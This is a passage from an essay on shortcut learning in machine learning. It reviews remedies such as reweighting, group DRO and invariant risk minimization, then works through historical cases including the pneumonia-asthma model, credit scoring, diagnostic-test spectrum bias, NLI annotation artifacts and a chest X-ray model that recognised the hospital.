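Competition for benchmark scores also had large benefits. The statistician David Donoho observed in 2017 that machine learning had succeeded essentially in fields that systematically used benchmarks (quoted in Campolo 2025, *State-of-the-Art*).

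Koch and colleagues worried about concentration but agreed that benchmarks had helped. Wealthy institutions paid to collect and label data, and everyone else could use it. Researchers shared datasets and software openly, and could compare methods without waiting for peer review or agreement on theory. Koch told AIhub that perhaps five graduate students could evaluate a paper in detail, while a benchmark score made its contribution clear to many more people.

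Stricter standards might have slowed progress. Lipton and Steinhardt noted that the 2012 AlexNet paper introduced several techniques without testing each one separately, and that some later proved unnecessary. But the experiments took so much computation, and the results were so good, that waiting for more tests might not have been worthwhile. The two also noted that high standards in economics can delay a paper for years.

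The correlation Donoho observed between benchmarks and machine learning's success may not be causal. People may have set up benchmarks mainly where progress was easy to score, and machine learning might have done well on those problems anyway. Even if benchmarks did cause the success, some of the test data could have come from different sources than the training data. The PASCAL contest of 2005 had public data, a ranking and a second test set from new sources. Other contests could have kept the competition and open sharing while reporting a separate score for each of two test sets.

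Lipton and Steinhardt thought authors could often meet higher standards with a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. A few days may be enough to discover that a model performs far worse on a second dataset. Fixing the model could take much longer, and a rule that rewards robust models helps only authors who know how to build them.

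## Whether researchers had a workable remedy

Researchers may have done little about shortcuts because few of the available remedies worked, which would partly excuse them for working on other problems. Larger networks and datasets were also raising accuracy on both new and familiar data, so competing for benchmark scores may have looked like the best remedy available.

If researchers lacked a workable remedy, rewards and ignorance explain less than they seem to about why practice changed so little. Whether that is true depends on how well the available remedies worked and whether anyone needed one before running a second test.

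### Reweighting

Shimodaira's method from 2000, which weights training examples to match the conditions expected in use, needs more than a handful of examples of each kind. If only 10 of the 10,000 cow and camel photographs show an animal on an unusual background, but the developer expects half to do so in use, each of the ten gets a weight of 0.50/0.001, or 500. One wrong label among them then moves a rule's score by five percentage points.

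Shimodaira also proposed a compromise, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists as more robust but biased:

weight(*x*) = [*p*_new(*x*) / *p*_training(*x*)]^λ, with λ between 0 and 1

At λ = ½, the weight of 500 falls to about 22.

Deep networks made weighting a less reliable remedy. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weighting mattered early on, but after enough training the networks behaved much as if the classes had been weighted equally. Weighting makes some mistakes count more than others, so it has little effect once a network gets every training example right. Penalizing large network parameters restored part of the effect, but nobody knew how large the penalty should be.

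*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang and Chatterji, 2021) traced the failure of importance weighting to the usual loss functions, whose penalty shrinks exponentially as a network becomes more confident in a right answer. Loss functions whose penalty shrinks more slowly restored the weights' effect. Importance weighting, the oldest remedy, had stopped working reliably on the networks that most needed it, and this fix came two decades after Shimodaira's paper.

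### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can sacrifice a small group of examples. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group does worst:

minimise over *f*: the largest, over all groups *g*, of (average loss of *f* on group *g*)

The cows and camels form four groups, one for each pairing of animal and background. The background rule gets every cow on sand wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shape rule has a worst-group accuracy of 93%, so group DRO selects it.

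Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appeared on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
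| Ordinary, usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong regularization | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong regularization | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, training stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Group DRO needed strong regularization because a network with no training errors has no worst group to improve. Weighting fails for much the same reason. In a second task, recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, group DRO with the usual settings did no better than ordinary training, with 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Strong regularization raised that to 86.7%. But regularization alone, which Friedman had recommended for drifting populations, made ordinary training on Waterbirds much worse.

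These gains are large, and average accuracy falls by a few points at most. But someone has to record the group of every training example. For the cows and camels, they would have to notice that background might matter and then label 10,000 backgrounds. Ye and colleagues call this a strong assumption. Anyone who has done that work already knows most of what they would learn from testing for the shortcut.

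### Features that predict equally well everywhere

Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, does not require anyone to name the misleading cue. The developer collects data from several sources, keeps them separate, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. More exactly, the method aims to represent the data so that a single classifier using that representation is the best possible one for every source.

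Suppose that half of the cow and camel photographs come from a country where 94% of the animals stand on their usual background, and half from one where 96% do. Classifying by background is then 95% accurate on average, while classifying by shape is 93% accurate in each country. Ordinary training produces a model that relies on background, and so does training for accuracy in the worse of the two countries, because 94% still beats 93%. But no single confidence level is right for that model in both countries, since it should be 94% confident in one and 96% confident in the other, while a model that relies on shape should be 93% confident in each.

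The practical version turns this into a penalty. If *R*ₑ(*f*) is the average loss of model *f* on source *e*, training minimises

Σₑ [ *R*ₑ(*f*) + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ when *f*'s outputs are scaled up or down slightly)² ]

The slope is zero when no small rescaling would help on that source. A large λ favours models for which this is true everywhere.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) soon showed that the method could fail. In a simple case where the features combine linearly, the paper proved that the method finds the right rule if there are more sources than unreliable features, and otherwise relies on some of the unreliable ones. Photographs from two countries would be enough if background were the only unreliable feature, but photographs also differ in lighting, season and camera. In more complicated cases, the paper showed that a model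 can look nearly perfect on every training source and still be wrong almost every time once the unreliable correlations reverse.

| Remedy | What the developer needs in advance |
| --- | --- |
| Reweighting | The mix of examples in use, and enough training examples of each kind |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example |
| Invariant risk minimization | Data from many sources, with a record of which example came from which |

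### A fair comparison in 2020

By 2020 researchers had spent about a decade on domain generalization, or training a model on several sources so that it does well on one it has never seen. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training on seven image collections. They gave every method the same networks, data and number of tuning attempts, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

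No method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. When the researchers tuned the methods on held-out data from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, invariant risk minimization 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results they compared it with on four of the datasets. They suspected that earlier researchers had compared new methods with a weak version of ordinary training that used smaller networks and less tuning.

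One of the datasets, Colored MNIST, contains a deliberate shortcut. The colour of each handwritten digit correlates with its label in two of the three sources, and the correlation reverses in the third. All nine methods averaged about 52%, but *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods do well on the first two sources and poorly on the reversed one. Adding another source with a reversed correlation to the training data brought worst-case accuracy much closer to the typical level, which the methods alone had not done.

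The tuning results make it less clear that the remedies were useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also chose each method's settings using data from the new source, though they did not consider this a valid way to compare methods.

| Accuracy on Colored MNIST | Tuned on the training sources | Tuned on the new source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Training for the worst source | 52.0% | 61.2% |
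| Invariant risk minimization | 51.8% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimization could prevent much of a model's reliance on the shortcut, but a developer who tuned it on familiar data would never have found the right settings. Finding them required a sample from the new conditions, as does a cross-dataset test.

This was a weaker test of group DRO because the researchers grouped the data by source, not by combinations of label and background, and so did not give the method the information that had made it work on Waterbirds. They said they had not shown that specialised methods cannot help. They wrote that each method assumes something stays constant between sources, and that nobody can test that assumption in advance.

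### Accuracy on familiar and new data

A year later, a large study seemed to support chasing benchmark scores. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and tested them on familiar and shifted data. In most of their comparisons, accuracy on one predicted accuracy on the other very closely:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + *b*

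Here Φ⁻¹ is a standard rescaling that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and *a* and *b* depend on the pair of datasets. The relation explained 98% of the variation for satellite images from later years and more than 99% for a remake of CIFAR-10. It was weaker for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where it explained 54% of the variation for networks not first trained on ImageNet.

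Changing a model's size, settings or training time moved it along the line relating accuracy on the old test to accuracy on the new data, but not above it. Models still did worse on the new data, often by a lot, but the surest way to improve their results on it was to improve their results on the old test. Researchers who had ignored shortcuts and worked on the benchmark could therefore claim to have done the right thing.

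The relation failed badly for models trained to find tumours in tissue images from breast-cancer patients. They were tested on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data and used different staining and imaging methods. Models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the relation also broke down on satellite images when some training labels were wrong and the model had fitted them all. It held again if training stopped earlier.

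Before Recht and colleagues published a similar relation for remade benchmarks in 2019, few people had grounds for relying on one. The later study's evidence that a second test was often unnecessary came from about 100,000 test evaluations.

### Where the remedies stand in 2025 and 2026

Specialised training still gives uneven results. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the 2020 exercise for models that combine inputs such as video and sound, training 7,402 networks. They describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal. The gain was small in sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% against 65.6% for ordinary training, but larger in diagnosing motor faults, where the best scored 78.2% against 69.9%. Networks trained on data from the new motor conditions did far better, scoring 99.9%. A developer could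 not have known which method to choose, because one that did best on kitchen videos with sound came last on the motors.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) is more encouraging. Delzer and Bender tested five remedies for image classifiers with little data and very strong spurious correlations. Methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than older ones, including group DRO. The most consistent method needs no group labels. It alters copies of pictures so that the model's answer changes, then adds them to the training data. Bender had helped to develop this method, so the test was not wholly independent. The other methods still needed group labels, and an automated tool for finding the groups worked poorly. The unusual groups were also scarce in the data reserved for tuning, so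 the researchers could not tune the methods reliably.

Large pretrained models have changed the problem but not removed it. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models trained on captioned pictures, mostly from the web. In one test, the models had to name a person's hair colour, and the only misleading cue was the person's sex. Another test, UrbanCars, had two misleading cues, which were a town or country background and a nearby object, such as a cow beside a town car. The figures below are rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

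| Measure | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Hair colour, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 |

When only model size differed, the larger model scored 4.2 points lower on average in its worst UrbanCars group, although size helped about as often as it hurt. More data and careful data selection were both associated with better results. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% in their worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size, though the models also differed in other ways. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the finding about size may not hold for much larger ones.

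Large datasets probably help in part because they leave fewer situations that are new to the model. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) found that success on images from a new source depended strongly on how well the pretrained model already matched those images to their class names. A theorem in Aaronson, Lee and Li's *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) also supports this explanation. It shows that rules that depend on few features carry over to new data, provided the old and new data overlap enough on the features that matter and those the rule uses. A training set with no cows on sand does not meet that condition if the model will be used on pictures of cows on beaches.

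Developers can also correct a model after pretraining, but this often lowers its accuracy in familiar conditions. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), further training on many kinds of spurious correlation made two vision-language models better at handling kinds they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) concerns training on judgments of which of two answers is better. Adding pairs marked as ties raised accuracy from 71.0% to 81.1% where the spurious features carried no information, and lowered it from 86.0% to 84.2% on data like the training set. That trade-off is good for most users, but it would lower a model's rank on a leaderboard that tested only on familiar data.

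### Checking without a cure

The lack of a good remedy explains much of the failure to fix shortcuts. Before 2019, developers could reweight data, use some early methods for combining sources, or collect better data. The lack of a good remedy explains much less of the failure to check for shortcuts and disclose them, because checking needed no new method.

A cross-dataset test needs a trained model and some labelled examples from another source. In the invented example, 100 photographs with evenly mixed backgrounds would be enough. The background rule would score about 50%, with a typical chance error of 5 points, and the shape rule would score about 93%. The developer would not have to suspect the background before running the test. Group DRO, by contrast, would need all 10,000 background labels.

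A developer who does suspect a particular cue can test it by removing everything else. In 2006, Ponce and colleagues trained classifiers on background features alone. The same test works for natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Sagawa and colleagues note that in one standard dataset, words such as "never" are common in contradictions. A developer can train a model on the second sentence alone. If the model does much better than chance, the examples contain a shortcut.

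Such a result shows that a shortcut is available, but the full model may not be using it. To find out, the developer can give the finished model pictures with the object missing. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied this test to LLaVA-1.6, an openly available vision-language model. In 56% to 65% of cases, the model's output wrongly indicated that the object was present. A specialised remedy cut this to between 12% and 23%. The remedy was new, but anyone with photo-editing software could have made the test.

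Checking was not always easy, because hospitals do not readily share patients' scans and some tasks had only one labelled dataset. Researchers have tried to predict accuracy on new data without labelling it, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that these methods fail on datasets with strong spurious correlations between groups and labels, where a developer most needs a warning. The object-recognition researchers of 2011 did not have these problems, because they had several public datasets that included cars.

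Checking a model for shortcuts was useful even without a new training method, though researchers may well have seldom looked for faults they could not repair. Some of the tissue classifiers that scored 95% at familiar hospitals also scored 95% at the new one, and a developer with labelled images from that hospital could have chosen one of those. Three of the models that Sarridis and colleagues tested were within about two points of one another on ImageNet but scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% in their worst UrbanCars groups. Someone who finds a fault can also collect the missing examples, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested for anyone who wants to classify cartoons, or tell users where the model is unreliable. An author with no remedy for the Waterbirds shortcut could still have reported the worst-group accuracy of 60.0% beside the average of 97.3%.

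## Cases in which the danger was acted on early

In the mid-1990s, a research group in Pittsburgh noticed that one of its models had learned a dangerous rule. The group kept its most accurate model away from patients because it could not tell what else that model had learned. Consumer lenders distrusted their models' good test scores because they expected their customers to change. Medical researchers had warned in 1978 that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if a study recruits the wrong patients. Separate disciplines, benchmark testing, publication rewards or a lack of remedies may explain why builders of image classifiers did so little. If so, those causes should have been weaker where people did act.

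### Asthma and the pneumonia models

The Pittsburgh project wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. These included a neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The data covered 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the rest. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

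That was a same-source test, and every model passed it. But Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule-learning program had learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalled that when he asked the project's doctors about the rule, they said the pattern was probably real. They explained that asthmatics notice breathing trouble early and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes to intensive care, and that the treatment works so well that they die less often than other patients. This explanation was based on the doctors' judgement, and the team had not measured these effects.

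Caruana pointed out that the rule would be useful to an insurer forecasting deaths. But if a hospital used it to decide which patients to send home, those patients would lose the treatment that had made the rule true.

Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the problem because they had received the same care as the patients in the training data. A cross-dataset test would probably have missed it too, since a hospital outside the original 78 would also have treated patients with asthma quickly. Care would have changed only once doctors began to follow the model. Before then, only someone who read the rule and knew enough medicine to object could have caught the fault.

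The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but people could correct it by hand. It calculates

log-odds of death = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (asthma) + *b*₂ × (cancer) + …

where "asthma" is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for everyone else. Suppose, to invent a figure, that *b*₁ is −0.3. A patient whose risk would otherwise be 11% then gets a prediction of 8.4% for having asthma. Setting *b*₁ to zero brings the prediction back to 11%, and a positive value raises it further. An expert has to choose that value, because all 14,199 patients were in hospital and the data do not show how asthmatics fare at home.

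The team could also have dealt with the asthma problem in the neural network, for example by retraining it without asthmatics. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected the network because nobody could tell what other misleading patterns it contained. If doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team decided to continue only with models that people could read.

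That worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the same patients. The model showed the asthma pattern again, and it also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Reading the rules had revealed one fault but not all of them. The rule sets in the 1997 study were also long, averaging 204 rules.

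The team lost little accuracy by rejecting the network. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a random patient who did badly a higher risk score than a random patient who did well. By this measure, the network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02 on the large dataset. On a second dataset the lead was much larger, with the network scoring 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. But *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that a rule-based model scored 0.85 on that dataset, and that logistic regression scored 0.83 when trained on half as many patients. The team might have found it harder to reject the network if it had been far more accurate than any model they could read.

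### Why the asthma case stayed obscure

The asthma rule does not appear in the 1997 paper or in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which described the rule-learning program. Both papers do state the assumption the rule violates, which is that patients very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. The 1997 paper adds that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be the ideal way to collect data, but would be unethical. A careful reader could therefore learn of the general danger, but not that the team had found an example of it.

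The 2005 paper, which Caruana wrote with eleven others, argued for a neural network, which it ranked first among eleven models. It estimated that using the network's predictions to decide which patients to treat at home could save almost $1.5 billion a year in the United States. Doctors following those predictions would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, of whom only five had died, needed intensive care or suffered a severe complication. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, so the estimate assumed that they would have done just as well at home. The paper listed this assumption, called its results preliminary and asked for further studies. Its discussion of the assumption does not mention asthma. It concluded that it was important to seek "the highest possible level of predictive performance".

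The decision not to use the model also meant there was no accident to report, which probably helped keep the case obscure. By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a good reason to describe it. They had developed a method that was readable and about as accurate as the best alternatives, and the asthma rule showed why readability mattered.

Most of what is known about the team's decision comes from one participant's recollections, published about twenty years later. The evidence is still much better than for the tank story, because Caruana and colleagues named the project and found the pattern again in the original data. But retellings have already begun to differ from the original account. The North Carolina Medical Journal, introducing an interview with Caruana, attributes the asthma error to "other similar models".

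### How lenders chose their models

A bank that lends to the wrong people loses its own money. To show how a classifier's performance changes over time, Hand used records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a major British bank between 1993 and 1997. About 9% were bad customers. He trained two classifiers, linear discriminant analysis (a weighted-sum method from the 1930s) and a decision tree, on every other customer among the first 5,000, using 17 facts about each customer. He then tested both on the customers he had skipped and on every second customer after that, up to the 60,000th.

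The tree did better than the other method at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. A bank cannot be sure that a two-year loan was good until the two years are over. By the time it knew how the first 5,000 loans had turned out, it would have been dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer, so the tree would have gone into use just as its lead was fading. These results come from one bank and one pair of methods, but they show how a test on customers from the same period could favour a model whose advantage would not last.

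Hand wrote that lenders update their rules every few months because performance degrades as customers change. Ross Gayler, a credit-scoring consultant, described a slower cycle in a comment printed with Hand's article (Gayler, 2006). He wrote that the oldest data behind a model are commonly three years old when a lender starts using it, and that the lender may then use it for another three years, and occasionally for more than five. Perhaps Hand was counting small adjustments and Gayler complete replacements, but neither cited a survey.

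Lenders rarely adopted the new credit-scoring methods that academics regularly proposed. Gayler did not think conservatism could fully explain this, because any lender with a better method would make more money and its competitors would have to follow. He gave several practical reasons. Lenders want to control what share of applicants they turn down, which is hard with a model that only answers yes or no. They have to justify every predictor, legally and to the business, which is easier if it is useful on its own than if it helps only in combination with others. They also tend to believe combinations are less stable over time. They avoid models that would change a great deal if an arbitrary choice were slightly different, such as counting a customer as in default after four missed months instead of three.

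Lenders could afford to be this selective because many different models predict about equally well. Hand gave a mathematical reason. Put the predictors on the same scale and combine them using positive weights that add up to one. If each of ten predictors has a correlation of 0.7 with every other, then the correlation between their plain average and any other such combination is at least

(1 + 9 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.73

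so changing the weights often makes little difference to the predictions. Gayler called this a great advantage, because it let modellers choose the model they expected to last. He thought that much of their value lay in anticipating changes rather than in fitting the data they had. One compromise he suggested was to fit a linear model first and then use a tree only for what it left unexplained.

These precautions were aimed at change over time, not at shortcuts themselves. Gayler readily accepted that the available predictors do not cause people to default. A lender could use a spurious correlation for as long as it held and then rebuild the model. That is workable when an error costs one bad loan and the bank eventually finds out. In medicine, the same approach could mean learning that asthmatics need hospital treatment only after some had been harmed by not receiving it.

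### The wrong patients in studies of medical tests

Ransohoff and Feinstein's *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978) reviewed a series of studies to find out why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after initial optimism. It identified two main problems. First, if the people who interpret a test already know the diagnosis, or the people who make the diagnosis already know the test result, their expectations can make the test look more accurate. Second, a study may include too narrow a range of sick and healthy people.

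Suppose a cancer test detects 95% of advanced tumours and 40% of early ones (the figures are invented). Its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, depends on the mix of patients:

sensitivity = (share advanced) × 95% + (share early) × 40%

The sensitivity is 89.5% in a study where 90% of the cancer patients have advanced tumours, but 51% in a clinic where only 20% do. The same arithmetic makes the background rule succeed on one collection of cows and camels and fail on another.

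Ransohoff and Feinstein thought better studies might have prevented the early enthusiasm for two tests, carcinoembryonic antigen (a blood marker for cancer) and nitro-blue tetrazolium (a test for bacterial infection). Doctors had already become disillusioned with both, so in medicine, too, this warning came after conspicuous failures. The case is therefore weaker evidence of early action than the other two cases.

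Practice seems to have changed slowly. A decade later, Begg and McNeil (1988) wrote that systematic bias could seriously hamper the assessment of new radiologic tests. They listed differences between patients, hospitals and radiologists among the sources of bias, and provided guidelines for avoiding them. The lesson has since become part of medical teaching. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, warns students about studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately, because these often leave out the unclear cases that doctors see in practice. The warning suggests that such studies still appear. But guidelines and course materials show what people taught, not how many studies complied.

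### Comparing the conditions

Before 2012, most image classifiers in research papers were competing on benchmarks, so they make a useful contrast.

| | Pneumonia models | Loan scoring | Medical tests | Image benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who would bear the cost of errors? | Patients | Lenders, and applicants they wrongly refused | Patients | Mostly other researchers |
| When would errors show? | After patients went home, unless someone read the model first | Within about two years, as loans went bad | Often after doctors had adopted the test | Seldom, without a second dataset |
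| Could people read the model? | Yes for the rules and logistic regression, no for the network | Usually | Not applicable | Seldom |
| Who could refuse it? | The project team, including its doctors | Managers, within legal limits on predictors | Doctors, by not ordering it | Reviewers, who expected high scores |

No single condition explains all three cases. Lenders bore the consequences of their own mistakes, but the pneumonia researchers would not have. The researchers also decided against the pneumonia network themselves, and no outside body rejected it. Doctors were free to stop ordering a poor test, but they first had to find out that it was poor.

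The pneumonia case gives some support to the idea that the separation between disciplines was part of the problem. The team that wrote the 1997 paper included doctors, computer scientists and two philosophers, Clark Glymour and Peter Spirtes, who had helped write a book on inferring causes from data. When the strange rule appeared, the team could ask a doctor about it. But people building image classifiers already knew that grass is not part of a cow, so the separation between disciplines can explain only part of the difference.

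The rewards for publishing explain the evidence better. Lenders had no use for a credit score that could be published but would not stay accurate. In Pittsburgh, some of the people who rejected a neural network when patients' lives were at stake later recommended one in a journal article about predictive performance. The article used different data and called for further studies, so the two positions do not strictly conflict. Even so, these people knew about the danger and left it out of an article to which it was directly relevant.

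The same-source test was no better at revealing faults in these cases than in image recognition. The pneumonia team and the lenders differed in not treating a good score as sufficient reason to use a model. Without a training method that could remove the fault, the pneumonia team chose another model, lenders rebuilt theirs, and medical researchers advised one another to recruit a wider range of patients. The lack of such a method therefore does not by itself prevent people from acting.

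But the pneumonia researchers and the lenders had two advantages that the builders of image classifiers lacked. First, their data consisted of a few dozen named facts about each person. A doctor can find and change the weight given to "asthma", but no single pixel in a photograph means "grass". Second, their simple models were nearly as accurate as the complicated ones, whereas giving up deep networks in image recognition after 2012 would have reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points. These two differences might explain the contrast as well as anything in the table.

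Three cases chosen because somebody acted cannot show which conditions lead people to act. Even with only two possible answers to each of the table's four questions, there would be sixteen combinations, and three cases can cover at most three. A fair test would also need cases in which the conditions were favourable and nobody acted. Stine's hiring model was one, since the company would suffer from the model's mistakes, and so were some of the medical systems that Sambasivan and colleagues heard about. Some of the best-known shortcuts later appeared in medicine, in neural networks that read chest X-rays.

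## The failures that drew attention and what changed after them

The failures that made shortcuts widely known came out between 2018 and 2021. Of the four best-known cases, the earliest involved language and the other three involved chest scans.

### Programs that read half the question

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how a second sentence relates to a first, so the second sentence alone should not be enough to do it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested this by training a simple text classifier on only the second sentences. On SNLI, a large benchmark, the classifier got 67.0% of the test examples right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, another benchmark, it got about 53% right, compared with 35%.

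The clues came from the way people had written the examples. Online workers saw a first sentence and had to write a second sentence for each of the three possible answers, and they found quick ways to do it. For a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "never", or described somebody as asleep. For a sentence that might or might not be true, they added a reason or a purpose. For one that had to be true, they made the original vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". SNLI's instructions probably encouraged this, since their sample answers for a sentence about two dogs running through a field included "There are animals outdoors."

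The researchers then retrained three leading models that read both sentences. They called a test example easy if the simple classifier had got it right and hard otherwise.

| Model | All SNLI test examples | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on clues in the second sentence. But all three models got about 70% of the hard examples right, roughly twice the rate of guessing, and I would expect a model that used only those clues to do very badly on them. The models must often have compared the two sentences. Some hard examples may also be hard for reasons unrelated to the clues. Still, the overall scores made the models look better at inference than they were.

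MultiNLI has an extra test set drawn from kinds of writing absent from its training data, so using it is close to a cross-dataset test. The classifier that saw only second sentences scored 52.3% on this set and 53.9% on the ordinary one. The shortcut still worked because workers had produced the sentences in the same way, even though the subject matter had changed.

Deleting the easy examples would not have solved the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" would make that word a sign of the other two answers. But checking for the problem was simple, and other researchers soon did. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Adam Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets in 2018 and, on six of them, did better than always guessing the most common answer.

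*Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced a deliberately difficult benchmark, reported ordinary scores alongside scores for models given only the second sentence of each pair. On one group of test examples, a model trained on the new data scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with only the second. Without the second figure, a reader might have thought the 43.3% reflected some skill at inference.

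### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on new X-rays from the training hospitals and from Indiana. The scores below are AUCs, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

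| Trained on X-rays from | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals looks like a great improvement until you test the combined model on each hospital separately. It scored 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's. A model can rank the mixture quite well by putting every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using anything in the lungs. The AUC of that rule is

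½ × (share of pneumonia X-rays from Mount Sinai + share of other X-rays from NIH)

In the whole collection these shares are 91.5% and 79.9%, which gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

A network that the researchers trained to tell the hospitals apart misidentified the source of only 14 of 30,450 test X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but it could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital.

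To find out whether the pneumonia models used this ability, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
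| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When disease rates were equal across the training hospitals, identifying the hospital did not help predict disease, and the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. As the rates moved apart in either direction, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a fall in score alone, because the researchers changed the link between hospital and disease and kept the rest as similar as they could.

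The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the combined model runs from 0.745 to 0.885. That model also had the highest Indiana score of the three in the first table, so pooling data from two hospitals may have helped it learn something useful as well as the shortcut. Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was so high partly because the program that labelled its X-rays counted cases that a radiologist had described only as possible pneumonia.

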